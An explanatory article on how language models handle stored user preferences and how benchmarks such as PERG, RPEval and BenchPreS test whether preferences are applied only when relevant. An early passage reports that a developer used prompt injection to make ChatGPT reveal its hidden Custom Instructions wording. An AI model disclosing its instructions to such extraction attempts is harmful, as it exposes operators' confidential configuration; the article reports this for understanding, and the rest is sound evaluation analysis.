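# Whether language models apply user preferences only when relevant, and how this is tested

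## What it means to apply a preference correctly

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which generate text by continuing the text they receive as input. A model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the companies behind the assistants store what users have told them ("keep it short", "I am vegan") and add it to the input of later conversations. This practice, called personalisation, saves users from repeating themselves, but it also means that a food preference is still in the input when the user asks about a tax form, and a good answer to that question does not use it. Selectivity is the ability to apply the preferences that fit a situation and suppress the rest. Most tests of selectivity date from 2025 and 2026, and most of them concern stated preferences, which the user has put into words, rather than preferences a system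 infers from behaviour.

### How a preference reaches the model

The oldest way to give ChatGPT saved preferences is a text box in the settings. *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2023) said the model would consider the box's contents every time it responded, so a teacher would not have to repeat that she taught third-grade science. It also warned that ChatGPT might at times overlook instructions "or apply them when not intended". The box has since grown and, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, now holds up to 1,500 characters on the cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. Its contents apply to all chats at once.

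On the day Custom Instructions launched, a developer known as swyx got ChatGPT to reveal how the feature worked. Simon Willison published the wording in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*. According to that wording, the user's profile appeared in every conversation and so was "not relevant to 99% of requests". Before answering, the model was supposed to judge whether the request was directly related, related, tangentially related or unrelated to the profile. If the wording is accurate, OpenAI expected from the start that the profile would usually not apply, and left the model to decide when it did.

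Memory, which came later, is text about the user that the company keeps between conversations and places in the model's input. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes saved memories as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, such as dietary preferences, and recommends them for anything it should always take into account. ChatGPT has also drawn on past chats since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. In 2026 the company replaced the list of separate facts with a prose profile, which a background process derives from conversations and updates without a prompt from the user (The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* cites as a drawback that the profile includes things ChatGPT inferred and the user never said. A line such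 as "prefers short answers" may therefore be the user's own request or the system's guess, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two.

*How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, lists several blocks of user text in ChatGPT's input in 2025, including a numbered list of dated memories (the user likes ice cream and cookies, the user lives in Seattle) and a block headed "Assistant Response Preferences". Such extractions may contain errors. The blogger noticed that when ChatGPT reproduced its input, it sometimes invented entries in the memory list from text further down.

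According to *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), earlier systems kept user records in a separate store and fetched only those that seemed to match the current question. As models became better at handling long inputs, developers adopted the simpler method of putting the whole memory, as text, at the start of the conversation, even though most of it has no bearing on the request. This method also includes preferences that a search by topic would tend to miss, such as a wish for short answers, which applies to questions on any topic. But the model then has to decide what is relevant while writing the answer.

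Companies can build memory differently. In September 2025 Willison found that Claude's memory then used two search tools, which the model called when it needed something from an earlier chat, and the user could see when it did. ChatGPT automatically included details of earlier conversations. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) retells the incident that led Willison to complain about this. He had uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to add a pelican costume. It also added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", and when he asked why, it replied that he had mentioned being there before.

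Users can write a condition into an instruction. In one example from Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions*, a bank compliance officer asks for references to EU regulations "when relevant". This helps only partly, because in practice the model still has to decide when the regulations are relevant.

### Relevant, irrelevant and conflicting preferences

A user might tell her assistant that she is vegan, wants short answers and likes jokes. She might then ask for a definition of inflation, a dinner plan for the week, and a letter to the tax office about a mistake in her assessment.

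| Request | Vegan | Short answers | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of inflation | Leave out | Apply | Optional |
| Dinner plan | Apply strictly | Apply to the explanations | Optional |
| Letter to the tax office | Leave out | Only as far as the facts allow | Leave out |

A preference is relevant to a request if it ought to change the content or form of the answer. Suppose a user has told an assistant that she doesn't eat beef and likes brief answers. Her diet is irrelevant when she asks what an economic term means. When she asks for a dinner plan, it is the most important thing the assistant knows about her, because a plan that includes beef stew is useless to her. Her wish for brevity is relevant to the definition, even though it has nothing to do with economics, because it concerns how she likes to have things explained.

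The letter is a harder case because, unlike veganism, her preference for jokes is relevant: it is about tone, and every letter has a tone. But an official deciding on her assessment may take jokes as a lack of seriousness, and she would bear the consequences. This makes it a conflicting preference, one that clashes with the current request, its intended reader, another preference or the facts. The other three clashes can also happen to this user. Her diet clashes with the request if she asks how to roast a chicken for her father's birthday. Her preference for jokes clashes with her preference for short answers, since a joke adds length. Brevity clashes with the facts when a definition is trimmed until it is wrong.

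Reasonable people could disagree about whether her preference for brevity applies to the letter. She asked for short answers addressed to her, but the letter is for someone else, who needs dates and sums. The cautious reading is that the assistant should keep its own remarks brief and make the letter as long as it needs to be.

Over-personalisation means letting a preference or personal detail shape an answer it should not shape, as with the sign in Willison's picture. Under-personalisation means ignoring a preference that should have counted, as with the beef stew. A single answer can do both, such as a letter that opens with a pun and contains two pages of padding.

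### Why similarity of topic is a poor guide

Software can't settle whether a preference is relevant just by measuring how close it is in meaning to the request, though many memory systems do something like this. They convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and fetch the stored items whose embeddings are closest to that of the request.

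*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a preference applied wrongly. A user asks for audio to help them fall asleep, and the system's memory records that they like music with a strong rhythm. Because both texts are about things to listen to, the system retrieves the preference, and the model may then recommend fast tracks to someone trying to sleep. The similarity between the texts shows only that they share a topic, and in this case the shared topic is what makes the preference harmful.

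Matching preferences to questions by topic can also miss preferences that apply. A wish for short answers shares no topic with a question about inflation, but the assistant should still follow it. Nor can topical closeness be used to decide how much weight a preference deserves. "Vegan" and "likes spicy food" are both close to a question about dinner, but an assistant may suggest a mild dish and not one containing animal products.

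Feng and colleagues also tried the method on their own test data, where the task was to sort preferences into three classes. A widely used embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, classified 36% of preferences correctly overall, and only 30% of those that called for suppression. Random guessing would get about a third right. They tested only one small model, and a larger one might do better, but the sleep example suggests that topic is the wrong thing to measure, even if a model measures it more accurately.

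The proposed alternative is to reason about why the user phrased the request as she did. For example, a user who wanted drums at bedtime would probably have said so. On this view, relevance depends on the user's purpose at that moment, and the wording of the request is evidence of that purpose.

### Three ways to write the rule down

To score a model, researchers have to turn these intuitions into a rule. Three groups have written different rules, and the same answer can pass one and fail another.

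Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, begin from correctness. Their framework, PERG, pairs multiple-choice questions that have a known answer with user preferences. For a question x, a set of preferences P and a response y, they call the response robust under these conditions:

- if P contains a relevant preference: Acc(y) = 1 and Followed(y, P) = 1
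- if P is empty or contains nothing relevant: Acc(y) = 1

Acc is 1 when the answer is factually correct, and Followed is 1 when the response appropriately incorporates a relevant preference. Okite and colleagues also write that a robust model should ignore irrelevant preferences, but the formula measures this only through accuracy. Using an irrelevant preference lowers the score if it leads to a wrong answer, but not if the answer is still correct.

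PERG defines preferences narrowly. A relevant preference may change how the model presents an answer, but not the answer itself. Wanting a concise solution qualifies, but wanting the model to solve equations by substitution does not, because PERG classes that as a constraint. A vegan's dinner plan also falls outside the definition, since her diet determines what the right answer is.

Feng and colleagues built RPEval for everyday requests with no single right answer, and labeled each pair of preference and request Ignore, Support or Dominate. Ignore means that the preference does not improve the response and may mislead it, such as a fondness for blue when the user wants a reading list. Support means that the preference can improve the response but is not required; their example is a taste for spicy food when the user wants a restaurant. Dominate means that the response must follow the preference,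 as when a vegetarian wants a restaurant. One of their checks on a label is whether the user would think of the preference while making the request. A vegetarian would always think of their diet when ordering food, but someone who loves Sichuan cooking would almost never think of it when checking the weather.

Feng and colleagues also use the labels to name three kinds of error. Under-personalisation is leaving out a preference labelled Support or Dominate. A filter bubble occurs when the model builds the whole answer around a preference that should have had less influence. Redundant information means mixing preference-based and general suggestions when the user wanted only one of the two. Their treatment of Support is somewhat inconsistent, because the definition makes such a preference optional but an answer without it still counts as an error.

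BenchPreS, a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, also considers who will read the response. Each situation t combines a recipient with a task, such as an agent of the US tax authority and a discrepancy to resolve. For every preference a in that situation, human annotators set a label g(t, a) to 1 if the model should apply the preference and 0 if it should suppress it. In the message to the tax agent, bold type gets a 1 and a humorous tone gets a 0. The misapplication rate is the share of preferences labelled 0 that appear in the response, and the appropriate application rate is the share of those labelled 1 that appear. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that applies every preference scores high on both and a model that ignores the memory scores low on both.

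The preferences in BenchPreS cover only how the assistant responds: its role, style, tone, markers such as emojis, and the user's nickname. BenchPreS would count a user's diet as a background fact rather than a preference.

These rules were written for different material and don't fit the vegan user exactly, so the verdicts below are approximate.

| Answer | PERG | RPEval | BenchPreS |
|---|---|---|---|
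| Correct, brief definition of inflation with an aside about the price of tofu | Pass | Error: diet should be Ignore | No verdict, as there is no outside recipient |
| Fully vegan dinner plan without a joke | No verdict, as no single answer is correct | Diet handled correctly; the missing joke is an error if jokes are Support | No verdict, as there is no outside recipient |
| Accurate, brief letter to the tax office with a pun | Pass | Error: jokes should be Ignore | Misapplication |

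If getting the facts of the tax case right counts as accuracy, the letter passes the PERG rule with or without the pun, because both versions are accurate and respect the wish for brevity. The rule doesn't account for preferences that are relevant to the task but should still be withheld. RPEval and BenchPreS do, so the pun counts as an error under both.

With the PERG rule, a researcher can check whether an answer is correct without judging whether a personal remark was appropriate. The rule also catches the more serious failure, since a personal detail that turns a right answer into a wrong one matters more than an unwanted remark about tofu. PERG is therefore not necessarily the worse test, though it misses remarks that are intrusive but leave the answer correct. The other two rules catch those, but they rely on someone's judgement about what was appropriate.

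Yoon and colleagues kept only clear cases in BenchPreS. They cut 49 candidate situations to 39, dropping, for instance, a negotiation with a former partner, and discarded any preference on which their three annotators disagreed. The annotators had agreed on 94.3% of the candidates, though all three also co-wrote the paper. This filter would probably remove a case like brevity in the tax letter, so a model's score measures its behaviour where the norms are plain and is little guide to how it handles doubtful cases.

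Feng and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate the labels, and two people then labelled about 1,000 of the items without seeing the model's labels. When a person disagreed with the model, the researchers showed that person the model's reasoning and asked whether they wanted to accept its label. They kept the item if everyone who had disagreed did so. People disagreed with the model on about 8% of items, and the researchers kept slightly more than half of those. This procedure corrects careless mistakes, but it also biases the final labels towards the model's, because the researchers asked only the people to reconsider.

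### Who does the marking

All three groups rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, because thousands of free-form responses are too many for people to read. In BenchPreS, DeepSeek-R1 judges only whether a given preference is visible in the text, and human labels determine whether it should be. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with a human annotator on 88.67% of 300 sampled cases. Okite and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to rate from 1 to 5 how well a response follows a preference, and count 3 and above as followed. They determine correctness separately by matching the chosen option to the known answer.

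RPEval uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. The model receives the correct label, checks whether the response matches it, and rates the severity of each kind of error from 0 to 5. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two human annotators (a weighted kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But GPT-4.1 also generated the requests, the preferences and the first draft of the labels, so its blind spots could affect the whole test even though its severity ratings match people's closely.

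### What earlier benchmarks rewarded

Before these tests, researchers mostly asked whether a model remembered a preference and followed it. Feng and colleagues reviewed four earlier benchmarks of personal memory, including PrefEval, and concluded that all four treat the stored information as if it were labeled Dominate. Yoon and colleagues compared their work with a partly different set of benchmarks and found that none of them tested suppression. Okite and colleagues report that neither PrefEval nor LaMP, a benchmark built on users' writing habits, includes irrelevant preferences. Researchers introducing a new benchmark have a motive to find gaps in the old ones, but all three groups agree about PrefEval. A model that worked every stored preference into every answer could have scored well on the earlier tests.

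At least one company still publishes a figure that seems to measure only how often preferences are followed. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that, in June 2026, OpenAI said "preference adherence" in its internal evaluations had risen from 55.3% to 71.3% with the new memory system. Judging by its name, this measure would not penalize an assistant for applying a preference where it doesn't belong, such as by putting jokes in a letter to the tax office.

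## Tests with factual questions

Factual questions can show when a preference makes a model's answers less accurate, because the right answer is the same for every user. If a model answers a question correctly when it is asked alone, but incorrectly when the input also includes a preference for short answers, the preference has changed an answer it should not have affected. Okite and colleagues built PERG, which they released in September 2025, around this comparison.

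### How PERG works

PERG has 7,208 multiple-choice questions from three older benchmarks. Of these, 5,170 come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and cover 21 subjects that require a good deal of reasoning, such as law, anatomy and abstract algebra. Another 1,221 come from CommonsenseQA, which is about everyday situations. The remaining 817 come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, such as the belief that a tin-foil hat blocks mind control.

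GPT-4o-mini read sample questions and proposed relevant preferences, all about presentation, and one of the researchers picked the 35 best. Typical preferences are for concise answers, practical examples, historical context, or a summary of key points before the answer. Each question gets one preference, because testing every preference on every question would have cost too much. Okite and colleagues did test every combination on two small models, and average accuracy was about the same as with one preference per question.

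The irrelevant preferences come from PrefEval, one of the earlier benchmarks, and are the same five for every question:

- The user dislikes self-paced learning and does better in scheduled classes.
- The user wants vegan skincare products.
- The user avoids educational websites that charge a subscription.
- The user prefers self-paced learning to scheduled classes.
- The user dislikes team-building retreats.

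Each model answers the questions without any preference and then with one relevant preference. Some models also answer them with the five irrelevant preferences, and with a mixed list of six preferences in which the relevant one is always third. The mixed list is the most similar to a real assistant's memory. The standard prompt also tells the model to tailor its answer to the preference, which makes a preference harder to ignore.

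### Four metrics and a worked example

PERG has four metrics, all error rates, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right without a preference. With a preference, 760 of those 800 answers stay right and 40 become wrong, while 30 of the other 200 become right. In addition, 24 of the responses to those 800 questions ignore the preference, including 4 of the 40 that became wrong.

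| Metric | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakage rate | Of the questions right without a preference, the share answered wrongly with one | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Alignment failure | Of the same questions, the share where the response does not follow the preference | 24 / 800 = 3% |
| Robustness error | Of the same questions, the share with either fault or both | (40 + 24 − 4) / 800 = 7.5% |
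| Performance variation | Of the questions right in at least one of the two runs, the share not right in both | 1 − 760 / 830 ≈ 8.4% |

Accuracy in this example falls from 80% to 79%, a net loss of ten correct answers per thousand questions. The 5% breakage figure alone overstates this loss because it leaves out the questions the model gets right only when the preference is present, which offset most of the broken answers.

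The gap arises because breakage counts only answers that change from right to wrong. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right. If a change in the input makes it guess again, it will miss about 19 of those 25 and get about 19 others right, so its breakage rate is 75% although its accuracy has not changed. Real models guess on some questions too. Okite and colleagues removed one source of chance by having every model always choose its most probable next word, but a model run this way can still switch answers when the wording of its input changes.

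### Results with one relevant preference

The scores below are out of date, because the newest models in PERG date from April 2025 and their makers have since replaced them. To save money, PERG tested GPT-4.1 on a random sample of 3,000 questions, and it tested the other models on the full set.

The last column is derived from the paper's published rates and does not appear in the paper. It gives the number of wrong answers that became right for every 100 answers that were initially right. The formula is 100 × [(1 − b) / (1 − v) − 1], where b is breakage and v is performance variation.

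| Model | Breakage | Alignment failure | Performance variation | Newly right, per 100 right without a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.0% | 0.6% | 8.5% | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.5% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 7.6% | 28.3% | 16.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 12.4% | 34.6% | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 10.6% | 8.6% | 29.6% | 27.0 |

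For GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, losses and gains nearly cancel, and each model ends up with about one fewer correct answer per hundred questions. Llama-3.1-8B breaks on one question in six but gains almost as many answers as it loses, so its breakage rate mostly reflects unstable answers. Mistral-7B loses twice as many answers as it gains, so the preference did real damage to its accuracy. The same is true to a lesser degree of GPT-4o-mini.

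Qwen3-32B gained far more correct answers than it lost when preferences were added, which is odd, since a preference for concise answers contains no information about chemistry. Something may have gone wrong in the run without preferences, such as responses ending before the model chose an option. The breakage rate does not reflect such a problem.

Okite and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust. Robustness error was 20.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.0% for Llama-3.3-70B, but some of that difference would appear even if preferences did no harm, because a smaller model guesses more often and its guesses are easier to disturb. Prompting didn't reliably help. Telling Mistral-7B to think step by step cut its breakage to 17.6% but raised its alignment failure to 15.9%. Pref-Aligner, a two-step method that adds the preference only after the model has answered, did better for most of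 the models tested.

Multiple-choice questions may also make the models look better than they are. When Llama-3.1-8B had to write out full solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, its breakage was 23.8% and it failed to follow the preference 46.6% of the time. But MATH differs from PERG's main questions in both difficulty and format, so it's unclear which difference accounts for these results.

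### How a preference turns a right answer wrong

The rates don't show why an answer changed, but Okite and colleagues also print some of the responses. One TruthfulQA question is how many times a cat can die. The options are that it can die nine times, that it has nine lives, and that it can die only once. When given no user preference, the model considers each option in turn, dismisses the nine lives as folklore, and correctly chooses the last.

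When given a preference, the model chooses "A cat has nine lives." It then explains that this is a popular saying, not a scientific fact, and illustrates it with a cat that survives a fall, a fight and a near miss with a car. The explanation counts against the chosen answer and shows that the model still had the relevant knowledge. The model chose the option that gave it something to illustrate.

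The printed preference is for context and background, but the caption attributes the error to a preference for practical examples, and the response does contain the phrase "a practical example". The researchers may have printed the wrong preference beside the response. Either preference could plausibly have led to the error. Such errors are especially likely on TruthfulQA because its wrong options are myths and sayings, and a myth usually comes with more background and better stories than the truth.

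In another TruthfulQA case, the user prefers answers that include context, and the question is whether evil spirits can possess people. The model answers correctly without the preference, but with it, the model writes a response twice as long, describes what various cultures and religions believe, and chooses "yes" as the most neutral option.

A preference for brevity can do harm in a different way, because models like Mistral-7B calculate in the text they write, and a shorter answer can leave out the calculation. In one MMLU problem, five more than four times an integer is 277, and the task is to find the integer. Mistral-7B works through the steps and correctly gets 68. When the user prefers concise solutions, it first gives the answer as 62, then adds a one-line justification that is also wrong.

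The clearest example of a preference leading to a wrong answer is a CommonsenseQA question about where a person has to carry books all day. The correct answer is "university", but the user dislikes uncreative responses. After mentioning this preference, the model selects "large city" as the option with the most room for creativity, giving the example of a superhero there who loves books.

These examples show that preferences cause at least some of the breakage, but not how much, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. Okite and colleagues also report that, on TruthfulQA, preferences for clarity and brevity cause the fewest errors. Preferences for context or examples cause more, and the researchers suspect this is because they make models overthink. They found no consistent pattern on MMLU. The pattern on TruthfulQA is only suggestive, because their charts plot error counts rather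 than rates and the groups of preferences differ in size.

### What irrelevant preferences add

For Llama-3.3-70B, moving from one relevant preference to the mixed list raises breakage only from 5.6% to 6.9%, but it raises alignment failure from 4.4% to 15.9%. The five irrelevant preferences therefore mainly make the model more likely to fail to follow the one that applies. The vegan user's assistant, for example, would still define inflation correctly but would more often fail to give the short definition she wanted.

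Alignment failure also rose for the other four models that answered with the mixed list. It went from 12.9% to 35.2% for Mixtral-8x7B, and from 19.5% to 78.2% for Janus-7B. Janus is a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained further to follow a large collection of user preferences, but this training did not teach it to pick out the right one.

Okite and colleagues take the rise as evidence that models struggle to separate relevant preferences from irrelevant ones. That may be right, but the mixed list is also longer than the single preference, and a model might follow a smaller share of any list of six, even if all six were relevant. The relevant preference is also always third, so its position could matter. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to test a list of only relevant preferences and shuffle the order.

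The breakage results give little evidence that irrelevant preferences are especially harmful. The figures below cover only the MMLU questions, because some of the CommonsenseQA figures look unreliable.

| Model | One relevant | Mixed list | Five irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.3% | Not reported | 15.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
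| Mixtral-8x7B | 18.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 22.5% | 21.4% |
| Janus-7B | 24.7% | 50.9% | 51.3% |

Two models break somewhat more often with irrelevant preferences, Mistral-7B breaks less often, and two hardly change. Only Janus gets much worse.

### Weaknesses in the design

PERG's biggest weakness is that every relevant preference is about style and every irrelevant one is about a topic, such as skincare or courses. A difference between the two settings could therefore come from either relevance or the kind of preference. A better design would also include style preferences that don't apply, such as wanting recipes in numbered steps when the question is about physics, and topical preferences that do apply. Relevant topical preferences are hard to include with factual questions, because they would usually change the right answer.

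The five irrelevant preferences are also inconsistent, since the user both dislikes and prefers self-paced learning. Three of the five concern courses and study materials, which are fairly close to the subject of an exam question. All 7,208 questions use the same five sentences, so the results may reflect those particular sentences more than irrelevant preferences in general.

Okite and colleagues also did not run the questions with a meaningless sentence in place of the preference. Across all the questions, Llama-3.3-70B breaks on 5.6% with a relevant preference and on 5.5% with five irrelevant ones, so perhaps any extra sentence would disturb it about as often. Models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording, and such sensitivity would produce losses and gains that nearly cancel, as they do for this model. The superhero answer shows that this sensitivity can't explain every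 error, but without the control, it is unknown how much of the 5.6% is due to the preference itself.

Some of the official answers used to calculate the metrics are debatable. One item in CommonsenseQA asks what a person would be doing while going to work and walking. The options include "walk", but the official answer is "listen to radio". A model that switches from one to the other adds to the breakage rate, though few users would call the change an error.

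Several results for CommonsenseQA also look wrong. With the five irrelevant preferences, Mixtral-8x7B has a breakage rate of 19.9% and a performance variation of 73.6%. By the formula for gains, for every 100 questions it answered correctly without a preference, it answered about 203 others correctly with an irrelevant one. With a relevant preference, the figure is between 6 and 7. There are only 1,221 questions, so a gain of 203 per 100 is possible only if Mixtral answered at most a third of them correctly without a preference. In that case, its accuracy with a relevant preference would be below 30%, on questions where guessing gets 20%.

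The most likely explanation is that the comparison used a different or incomplete set of answers as its baseline. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Janus-7B show the same pattern in both the mixed and the irrelevant settings, with variation rates between 76% and 82%. It also appears for three of the four affected models in the runs where they criticised their own answers. The conference version Okite and colleagues published in November 2025 has the same numbers as the preprint. The results for Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B don't have the problem, and neither do the MMLU figures in the table above, so the main comparisons still hold. The four affected models' overall breakage and variation rates in the mixed and irrelevant settings are less reliable.

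### Accuracy when the preferences ask for more

Measuring net accuracy partly avoids the problem with breakage, since random switches between right and wrong answers tend to cancel out. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) reports net accuracy for 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It takes 100 problems from each of ten benchmarks and pairs each problem with ten invented users, for a total of 10,000 cases.

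Each user has a profile for each problem, which lists the features of an explanation that matter to them, what they want for each feature, and how much weight it carries. For a medical question, one user might want plain language and reassurance, with most of the weight on reassurance, while a student revising for an exam might want the technical terms. The same user can have different profiles for different problems. A language model decided which features were relevant, and three people who checked a sample agreed with one another only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463), which suggests that even people find relevance hard to judge.

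The models worked under three conditions:

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 65.2% |
| The problem and the user's full profile | 61.8% |
| The problem and a chance to ask the user questions | 60.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 3.4 points when the model was given the profile, and by another 1.7 when it had to ask for that information instead. Since the first drop happened without any dialogue, Li and colleagues attribute it to having to satisfy the preferences. The effect varied widely between subjects. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 12.1%, while on CommonsenseQA it rose by 5.4%.

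This loss is harder to dismiss as instability than PERG's 5%, because it is a net loss, counted after gains are subtracted. It is also larger than the net loss of about one answer in a hundred that the PERG figures imply for GPT-4.1. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues want models to change how they solve a problem for different users, for instance by avoiding advanced calculus for a beginner, while PERG excludes such requests as constraints. A person who had to solve a competition problem without calculus would probably make more mistakes too, so some of the 3.4-point loss may be a reasonable result of the harder task.

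They conjecture that because companies train models heavily on mathematics problems with checkable answers, the models come to rely on a few dependable methods and do badly when a preference makes them use another. None of their experiments isolates this effect. They also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length as the profile, so the length of the input could account for some of the loss.

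The models were not good at finding out what users wanted, either. They could take up to five turns but asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average. Li and colleagues found that in 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark, the answers after questioning suited the user less well than those the same model gave without trying to personalise.

PrefDisco has a serious gap as a test of selectivity because its profiles contain only preferences that are supposed to matter. Li and colleagues state that they do not study over-personalisation. Their figures measure how much performance a model loses when it applies relevant preferences, but not whether it would ignore irrelevant ones.

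### Measuring against a noise floor

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related problem, has the control that PERG lacks. It tests whether personal details in memory change a model's reasoning on questions unrelated to them. The details are attributes such as age, occupation, income or disability, not preferences. The questions have no single right answer and cover topics such as careers, money and ethical dilemmas. The main set contains the 422 questions for which three annotators agreed that the asker's identity made no difference.

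Fang and colleagues compare the reasoning in responses, because accuracy can't be measured when questions have no right answer. A language model labels each step of a response with the kind of value it appeals to. The four broad kinds are social (how people should treat one another), practical (getting things done), protective (preventing harm) and personal (inner experience), which are divided into 11 narrower ones. Two metrics then measure how much the sequence of labels differs when a personal detail is included. Both metrics range from 0 (identical sequences) to 1.

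Suppose a user asks how to handle a dispute at work. Without memory, the model reasons in three steps, labelled protective, practical and social. With a note that the user is young, the steps become personal, practical and social. Two metrics measure the change. Dynamic time warping aligns the two sequences in order as well as it can, counts the mismatches, and divides by the length of the longer sequence, which gives about 0.33. SRI averages two parts. The first is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the longer length, which is also about 0.33. The second uses a standard statistical distance to compare how often each label occurs, regardless of order, and is about 0.58. The SRI score is therefore about 0.46.

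A score of 0.46 is hard to interpret by itself, because a model's reasoning varies somewhat even without added text. Fang and colleagues therefore measured that variation and used it as a floor. They also tested two kinds of added text whose effects they could predict. Filler words, blank space and punctuation should have no effect, while news of a major life event, such as a bereavement or the loss of a job, should have a large one.

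The results for the filler and the life events were as expected. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the filler raised the time-warping score by 11.3% over the floor, which was not statistically significant, and the life events raised it by 77.8%. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the increases were 2.0% and 23.2%.

Personal attributes fell between the two. All ten categories shifted the reasoning significantly more than filler did in all four models Fang and colleagues tested. The shifts were largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B, at roughly 0.75 to 1 standard deviation on the SRI metric, and about half that size in GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1. Being transgender or having a disability tended to produce the largest shifts, while age and education produced smaller ones.

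So text about the user can have an effect that extra characters alone do not. This makes it less likely that the PERG results are due entirely to longer input. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns user attributes and open-ended questions rather than preferences and factual questions, and it measures shifts in reasoning, not errors. Fang and colleagues call the shifts risk signals rather than direct evidence of harm, but they also report that people rated the affected answers as less helpful and more distracted.

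Their control is also rather weak. A row of dots has no content at all, so comparing it with "I am 70 years old" can't separate the effect of information about the user from the effect of adding any statement. A sentence such as "The Danube flows through Vienna" would be a stricter control, because it has content but isn't about the user. If that sentence shifted the reasoning as much as the user's age did, the shift would come from adding any irrelevant statement and would have little to do with personalisation.

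The same comparison would be easy to add to PERG. A researcher could run each question again, once with a filler sentence as long as the preference and once with an impersonal fact. If the impersonal fact broke 4% of Llama-3.3-70B's correct answers, only about 1.6 points of its 5.6% would be attributable to the preference. If it broke almost none, the 5.6% would be much stronger evidence that a style preference can make a model answer incorrectly.

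## Tests with everyday requests

Because a request for a packing list or birthday present ideas has no single right answer, researchers detect misplaced preferences by looking for faults other than incorrectness, such as details about the user that don't belong or missing suggestions the user would have wanted. Six groups published tests of this kind in 2026. They differ in how they decide that a preference was out of place and in whether they also penalize a model for ignoring a preference it should have used.

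### Writing preferences to fit a request

Feng and colleagues released RPEval, with its labels Ignore, Support and Dominate, in January 2026. They wanted requests like the ones people really type, which are short and rarely mention anything in memory. Someone who starts from a preference may well write a request that hints at it, so they started from the request and worked backwards:

1. They wrote 20 everyday scenarios by hand, and GPT-4.1 extended these to 100. Each scenario is an activity with a reason behind it, such as a trip to bring the family closer together.
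2. GPT-4.1 wrote five to ten short requests for each scenario, about 800 in all.
3. For every request and every label, GPT-4.1 invented roughly five to ten preferences that would deserve that label. For a family trip and the label Ignore, it might invent a taste for horror films.
4. GPT-4.1 then graded and rewrote the results. Of about 15,000 items, 8,255 got full marks.

People checked a sample of these items, and 953 survived as the test set: 691 Ignore, 129 Support and 133 Dominate.

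A drawback of working backwards is that the wording of a preference partly reveals its label, because GPT-4.1 was instructed in the rewriting step to phrase weak preferences casually and strong ones with more detail and emotion. Wording is a less reliable clue in real memories. "I am vegan" is phrased as plainly as "I like blue", even though being vegan rules out many meals.

### What the errors look like

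In one RPEval item, a parent who likes protein-rich food asks for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who has started to enjoy vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken and vegetable rolls, tofu stew, a vegetable omelette, beef salad, and a shrimp stir-fry. Feng and colleagues classify this as a filter bubble, because the parent's own preference shaped every dish.

Another user, who likes elegant tableware, wanted a checklist for a camping trip with a dog. GPT-4.1 gave a sensible list, then added stylish bowls, decorative mats and a small vase of flowers. These additions count as redundant information. In the example of under-personalisation, a Qwen model recommended three films to a user who dislikes films over two hours, although all three were longer than that according to its own response.

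RPEval also covers impractical suggestions and wordiness, which are less about strategy. For example, when a user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family drive with children, GPT-4.1 impractically proposed an unpaved road and a hike on a wild section of the Great Wall. In an example of wordiness, a list of calming crafts for a child opens and closes with remarks about the parent's video games.

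The harm clearly varies. The vase is silly, the hike could be dangerous, and the parent might be quite happy with the chicken rolls.

### How often irrelevant preferences get in

Feng and colleagues gave models two tasks. In one, the model chose a label for a preference. In the other, it wrote an answer, and the judge decided whether the answer treated the preference as the label required. Both prompts included an instruction to consider whether the preference applied. The scores below are shares of correct responses with one preference in memory.

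| | Label: Ignore | Label: Support | Label: Dominate | Answer: Ignore | Answer: Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
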